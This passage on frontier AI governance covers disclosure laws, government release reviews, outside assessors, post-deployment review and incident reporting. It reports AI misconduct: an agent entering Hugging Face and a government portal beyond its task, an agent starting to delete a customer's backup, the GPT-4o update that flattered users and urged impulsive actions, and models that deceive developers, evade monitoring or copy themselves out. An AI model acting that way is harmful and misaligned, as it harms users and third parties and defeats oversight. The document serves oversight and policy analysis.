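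OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, but although their contents overlap, they go to different readers. California requires companies to publish the report, while the EU report can go to the AI Office through a secure channel, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. OpenAI also publishes details in system cards, which California accepts instead of a separate report if they contain the required information. Anyone comparing the documents therefore needs to know which version the company published.

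Some of OpenAI's wording is looser than the code's. Under the code, a company can skip a six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" haven't changed. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as using a tool. OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. If OpenAI connected an unchanged model to a new tool, it might be able to skip the six-monthly update under its own wording but not under the code. A separate clause does commit OpenAI to an update if new integrations materially increase the risk, but the company judges what is material.

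The framework defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. California's law also counts serious injuries. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses for its own decisions, sets a financial threshold at least 100 times higher. A reviewer at OpenAI who writes "no risk of severe harm" has to say which definition applies, because a $5 billion disaster would pass the $1 billion threshold but fall short of the Preparedness Framework's.

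California and New York can both fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. California can fine up to $1 million for each violation. New York can fine $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois uses the same amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large.

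Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise it could keep without consulting anyone. The laws require a framework to describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but a regulator who accepts the word "may" will have little to enforce.

### American government review before release

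The state laws give governments documents but no power to block a release. In June 2026, the US government exercised what was nearly a veto, without written rules for doing so.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions meant to stop it from helping attackers. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon got past one of the protections. Anthropic says they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placed Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same.

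*OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, a Decoder article based on reporting by The Information, says that Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government on Fable's security before launch and that officials did not object to the planned release. The article suggests that politics may have played a part, because Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

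While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. A recent executive order had described government review of new models as voluntary, but Lutnick warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies, even though it had already shared its plans with senior officials. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want this arrangement in the long term.

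A staged release to approved customers is a reasonable way to handle a model with strong cyber abilities, and OpenAI later chose something similar for Astra. The weakness of the June reviews was that nobody had published the criteria for passing. Anthropic said there were no rules, protocol or playbook for getting Fable back online. When the criteria are unknown, a company can't tell what evidence to prepare, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

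In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body for AI, according to TechCentral. It would be modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test the most capable models for cyberattacks, biological threats and deception.

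At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block a model.

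Thirty days is long enough to test specific obstacles to an attack and then retest them, since the Frontier Model Forum estimates that such tests can take up to a couple of weeks. It isn't long enough to examine a full safety case from scratch, since the outside review of Google DeepMind's case took three months. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before launch.

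Critics doubt that a voluntary scheme would work. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that similar international bodies succeeded because countries that ignored them faced real penalties. The proposal doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The government would also keep its export-control powers, so officials could still suspend a model that had passed every test. The main benefit would be a published list of tests, which would make it harder for officials to present such a suspension as routine.

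### Late, thin and missing documents

Lawmakers in California and New York gave the same reason for making reports compulsory. They found that the major developers had already adopted public frameworks voluntarily, but that some didn't report consistently or in enough detail.

In 2025, several companies released models before publishing a model or system card, or without publishing one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. It called the first version experimental and said the card would come with general availability. Many people were already using the model, so the label made little difference to the risk. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

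These examples show why a deadline has to depend on who can use a model rather than on what a company calls the release. Under California's definition, a model called "experimental" still counts as deployed if outsiders can use it. The examples don't show how often documents are late.

A document can be published on time and still have too little detail to check. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues scored in 2025 included a sample question. The EU's rule about random samples should fix this for the AI Office, but not for the public.

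In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own Preparedness Framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had released. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in its tests. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law.

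OpenAI's reading may be what it intended, but a company that interprets its own rule at launch will usually find an interpretation that permits it to launch. It can avoid the dispute by stating the conditions exactly, for example "a model that is High for cybersecurity and can work alone for more than a day". If reviewers still find an ambiguity, they should resolve it in writing before they see the test results, and publish the clarification with the framework.

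California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a loss of control in 80 incidents and an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The state still has to prove these allegations. A system card would be poor evidence for either side, since it describes a model and not how managers handled warnings about it. Decision records, dissents and incident logs would be much more useful, but outsiders almost never see them.

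### What an assessor can check

A careful reader can find contradictions in a system card but not what the company left out. Outside assessors can find those omissions if they have access to the underlying records and the people who made them.

| Claim in a public document | What an assessor could do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 55% | Repeat part of the test and read randomly chosen attempts | The exact build and the full transcripts |
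| Staff saw no serious misbehaviour in internal use | Search for cases that the monitoring missed | Activity logs and past alerts |
| Training didn't reward deception | Examine the graders and the attempts they scored highly | Training data and saved versions of the model |
| The company followed its framework | Compare the decision record with the rules and interview people who disagreed | Internal documents and staff |

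*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* borrows accounting's distinction between audit and assurance. An audit checks a company's statements against its records. Assurance also examines how the company produced those records, for example by interviewing employees and observing how they work. Checking the 55% is an audit, while assurance would also include finding out whether the evaluation team felt able to report a bad score.

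The researchers tried their method on a tool that tags business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and asked six experts for their views. They found specific problems in these systems, but nobody has shown that the method would work on a frontier model. The researchers also don't claim to have shown that a better process makes a system safer.

Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. California and New York let developers redact trade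 secrets and material that could threaten security or public safety. Developers there must describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years. Unlike the public, an Illinois auditor can check whether a redaction hid a dangerous method or an embarrassing result.

The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. The audit should reveal if the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but it won't help much if the developer made only vague promises. Another weakness is that the developer hires its own auditor.

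*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims. It argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment. The law currently requires developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it allows them to report no involvement at all.

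SB 53 also lets employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks report to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public or has broken the law. The company may not punish them for it. Employees may know that a document is missing long before an auditor asks for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

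### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November are more limited.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
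| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower subject than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. According to ITPro, OpenAI believes this access will help assessors find failures the company hadn't anticipated. The company presents the agreements as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement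 that includes independent assessments of safety controls. It has agreed in outline to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up lasting about eight weeks in early 2027.

Zvi objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but will study a single training run instead.

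Three former OpenAI safety researchers go further and say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. All three worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access that week, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. The three have a reason to be critical because they were fired, but they also know from experience what an outside investigator can and can't get from the company.

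OpenAI says that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. That is a fair concern, since every additional person with access to the weights or to working jailbreaks could leak them. But it doesn't explain all the limits, because reading Slack messages wouldn't let an assessor copy a model, and the company already trusts thousands of employees with ordinary internal messages.

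An assessor with employee-level access can come across a problem by accident, while one whose access is set by agreement must suspect a problem before requesting the relevant records. For example, if engineers discussed a failed shutdown drill in a chat channel, someone with employee-level access might see the discussion while looking for something else. An assessor with access only to evaluation data would have no reason to ask for it.

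Apollo's publication rules with OpenAI are better than its access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR had weaker rights when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year.

Conversations with staff are harder to use. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored an alert. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from monitoring logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings. Readers would then know that something was in dispute, but they might not know what it was.

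OpenAI could answer the strongest criticism without giving anyone access to its Slack. It could ask one assessor to compare every requirement in the Preparedness Framework with the signed documents from each gate for a single release, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The assessor would need the decision record, the dissents and a few interviews. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had met the framework's requirements, and nobody outside the company had the documents to settle it.

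## Review after deployment

A release decision relies on predictions, such as how many attacks will succeed and how customers will use the system. At the post-deployment review, the operations lead compares those predictions with what happened and records the findings in a report. The reviewers use the report to decide whether the system can stay in use.

### The review report

The coding agent's approval expires on 21 May, so its company holds the first review in mid-May, after two months of use. The report might contain this table:

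| Subject | Prediction at release | Result after two months | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Identity checks keep criminals out | Staff closed three accounts, one of them stolen from a real customer | Check identity again after unusual logins |
| Failures | The agent goes beyond its task in 1 of 10,000 sessions | 1 of 9,000 | Accept |
| Safeguards | 1% of hidden-instruction attacks succeed, with a limit of 2% | 9 of 400 succeeded, or 2.25% | Repair and retest the filter |
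| Incidents and near misses | None | The agent began to delete a customer's backup, and monitoring stopped it | Add the case to the monitoring test |
| Changes since release | None without approval | The agent is now on build 226 | Check that the old results still apply |
| Residual risk | Two successful attacks a month | 4.5 a month | Ask the executive to decide again |

Nine successful attacks in two months are probably more than bad luck. At a rate of two a month, the company should expect four, and if the attacks succeed independently, the chance of nine or more is about 2%.

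The operations team also needs to know how many attacks reached the agent. If 900 had reached it, the success rate would be 1%, as predicted, and the filter would be working as well as it did in the tests. The executive would still have to decide again, because they had accepted only two successful attacks a month.

Some successful attacks go unnoticed, so the team should estimate how many it misses. It can plant harmless hidden instructions on web pages and, each time the AI system follows them, check whether monitoring reports it. If monitoring reports 30 of 50 such cases, it catches about 60% of them, so nine reported real attacks suggest about 15 in total.

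The EU code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses are usually more common than incidents, so they give reviewers more to learn from. Under the code, a near miss involving a similar model can also be a reason for a developer to reassess its own model, so reviewers should read about competitors' incidents too.

The code suggests sources of evidence such as user feedback, anonymous reports, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and a version with the fewest protections, including the reasoning of both where available. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more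 than 30 business days.

### What reopens a gate

A reopening trigger is a change or event, defined in advance, that sends a released system back to an earlier gate. Developers have published few numerical triggers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records two from Anthropic's policy at the time, which required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning.

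Legal texts mostly let developers decide which changes to a model require new documents. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework what counts as substantial (GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025, a copy of the law as signed). Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed.

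A test can also stop being useful when models become so capable that another month of high scores adds almost no evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an internal model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Only the numbers in the first row of this table come from a developer's policy. The other limits are suggestions for the coding agent.

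| Trigger | Limit | Gate that reopens | Artifacts to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Four times the effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning | Training and internal-use review | Security review, all test reports, safeguards report, safety case |
| New tool | Any tool missing from the system description | Design review | 16 artifacts, listed in the next table |
| New user group | Any group missing from the decision record | Release decision, or design review if the group brings new hazards | Safeguards description, monitoring plan, safety case, decision record |
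| Better prompting or fine-tuning | Anyone gets the agent above 60% on the hacking tasks | Evaluation sign-off | Tier record, dangerous-capability report, safeguards report, safety case |
| Serious incident | One | The gate that approved the failed protection | Hazard analysis, evidence for that protection, incident plan |
| Expired test | The result's expiry date, or a score above 95% | Evaluation sign-off | Evaluation plan and report |

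When a gate is reopened, the company has to decide whether customers can keep using the system in the meantime. If a test has expired, a few days' grace may be reasonable. After a serious incident, the company should switch off the affected function before investigating.

### The coding agent gets a new tool

Suppose the company wants the agent to publish code directly to customers' live websites. Until now, the agent has written code and a person has published it. The model's weights would stay the same, but a mistake could take a business offline before anyone sees it.

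| Gate | Needs a new version | Can stay as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | System description, hazard and threat analysis, evaluation plan, containment plan | Tier record, capability forecast |
| Data sign-off | Nothing | Data documentation, filtering evidence, review of training environments |
| Training and internal-use review | Security review, test of monitoring and shutdown | Training safety case |
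| Evaluation sign-off | Evaluation report, dangerous-capability report, outside evaluation report | Nothing |
| Release decision | Safeguards description, safeguards report, safety case, model card, monitoring and incident plan, decision record | Nothing |
| Post-deployment review | Re-evaluation schedule | Nothing |

Sixteen of the 24 artifacts need a new version and six can stay as they are. The other two, the review report and the periodic risk report, cover the new tool when they are next due. If the company trains the agent to use the tool, data sign-off also reopens, because the new exercises and graders need approval.

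The tier record doesn't change because the agent is already in the highest tier. If the agent were in a lower tier, this tool could easily be a reason to move it up. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

Comparing digests in the evidence manifest won't show that the old hacking score is out of date. The inputs listed for that score are the weights and the command-line tool, and neither has changed. The team should therefore list all the agent's tools as inputs to every test of what it can do.

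In the new tests, the agent publishes 300 changes to copies of real websites without an outage. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean ten outages a day if customers publish 1,000 changes a day. The executive therefore approves the tool on condition that someone at the customer confirms each change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had gone through its usual checks. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

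OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

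The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.

The A/B test was probably a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to earn them in the test, even if its answers are bad for the users who rate them.

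Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and good metrics, and it launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
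| Sunday 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model isn't behaving as expected, and change its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The monitoring was quick, and OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. But the update had already reached all of its intended users. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, though it might not have revealed the fault, since the A/B test had tried the model on a small group and missed it.

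The gap in the tests began at the design stage. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that work hadn't become part of the launch process. In the artifact matrix, this would appear as a hazard with no corresponding test.

OpenAI changed its launch process in several ways:

- It can block a launch over deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
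- It is adding tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Announcements of small updates will explain known limitations. OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

The new blocking rule addresses the mistake, but OpenAI doesn't say how strong a tester's worry must be to stop a launch. OpenAI could again dismiss a vague complaint because the metrics look good. A company could make the rule firmer by deciding beforehand that if, say, two of ten testers feel something is wrong, the launch waits until someone has read their conversations and explained the problem.

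### Deadlines for reporting incidents

After some incidents, the developer must notify a government as well as reopen a gate. The EU deadlines below come from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, and the California deadlines come from the section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces.

| Event involving the model | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
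| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

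Companies that sign the EU code report incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

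In California, developers send ordinary incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. They send the 24-hour warning to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. A basic report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

The Californian law covers far fewer events. As signed in 2025, it counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

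- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

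Under the EU code, a developer whose weights were stolen would have five days to report the theft. In California, it might not have to report the theft if nobody was hurt. Under the same condition, it might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, unless the agent's deception of its developer met the fourth definition.

Under both sets of rules, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered an Australian government portal, and none of those days would count toward such a deadline. The review report should therefore give two intervals for every incident, the time from the event to its discovery and the time from discovery to the report.

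### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Most reviews cover one system, but some risks build up across a company's models. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess overall risk every three to six months and review past decisions, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of Anthropic's reports examines eight main pathways to harm, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself out of the company, and lists changes in protections since the previous report.

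The August 2026 report shows how useful it can be to check an old prediction. Anthropic had discovered that contractors' conversations with its models ran without its filters for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were already missing when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February. That report hadn't included the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

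Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. That is sensible, because a company that has just found one unmonitored platform should have less confidence in its list of platforms.

An outside review by METR (2026) found a different weakness. The February report argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, partly because of problems with its analytical rigour. METR published the review in May, more than two months after the report.

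GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the reports valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers since April. That makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer or avoid a review.

### When updates come faster than reviews

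OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, about one every ten weeks. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. A company that spent that long reviewing each update would not finish before the next one was ready, and many products change every week.

One option is to review only what changed. Anthropic (2025) did something similar with a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, which set conditions for extending its conclusions to later models. Opus 4.1 met these conditions, so it didn't need a new report, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 failed to meet them. Clear conditions like these save work on minor updates while still catching larger changes.

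Changes can interact, so approving each part separately is risky, as the GPT-4o update showed. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and nobody will test them all, so the team should always run a core set of tests on the complete build. Reviewers can then limit the new paperwork to the parts that changed.

#### Approving changes in advance

In 2022, Congress gave the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The last column applies them to the coding agent's web filter.

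| Part | What the FDA asks for | Example for the web filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific planned changes | Retrain the filter on new attacks, at most once a month |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and update procedure | Try 1,000 attacks, and install the new filter only if 2% or fewer succeed |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | A stricter filter may block pages that programmers need |

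When an engineer switched to a faster filter in build 210, the success rate of attacks rose to 9%. This plan would have required the engineer to test the filter before installing it, and the filter would have failed the test.

These plans suit narrow changes with measurable effects. They work badly for retraining a general-purpose model, which can change behaviour the plan doesn't list. A plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025 would probably have used the tests OpenAI already had, and the sycophantic update did well on those tests. An AI developer that approved its own plans would also lack the FDA's independence, so someone outside the product team should sign them.

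#### Safety cases that change with the system

Developers can also continuously update a safety case. Each claim has a live measurement and a limit, and if the measurement crosses the limit, the claim loses its approval until someone reviews it. For the coding agent, the claim about hidden instructions would depend on the monthly attack test, and the claim about stopping the agent would depend on the latest shutdown drill.

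Live measurement catches gradual decline much sooner than a review every six months. But it covers only the dangers someone thought to measure, and a rare disaster may happen without any earlier signal. Software can update the numbers in a safety case, but a person still has to judge whether the argument makes sense. If the safety case changes every day, its approvers may stop reading it, so they need a summary of what changed and a fixed date for rereading the whole argument.

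Between tests, a developer can rely on a buffer. According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses alert thresholds for its Critical Capability Levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either. The buffer must be larger than any plausible jump in capability between tests. The coding agent beat its forecast by 18 percentage points, so a 10-point buffer would have been too small.

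#### Limits on cumulative change

Small updates can add up to a large change that nobody fully reviews. Suppose the company skips a full review whenever an update raises the agent's hacking score by no more than 2 percentage points. The agent starts at 55%, so three such updates could take it to 61%, above the 60% limit, without a full review.

Comparing each build with the last one that had a full review prevents a series of small increases from escaping full testing. If each new model used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would reach Anthropic's old fourfold trigger. But the third new version would use 3.4 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, and the fourth would use 5.1 times as much, so the fourth would need full testing.

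A limit on how much a system may change before a full review should come with a time limit. The coding agent's company could approve planned filter updates based on their test results, run the core tests on every build, and hold a full review every six months or as soon as the hacking score rises 3 points above that of the last fully reviewed build. That rise would bring the score to 58%, leaving reviewers a 2-point margin before it reaches 60%.
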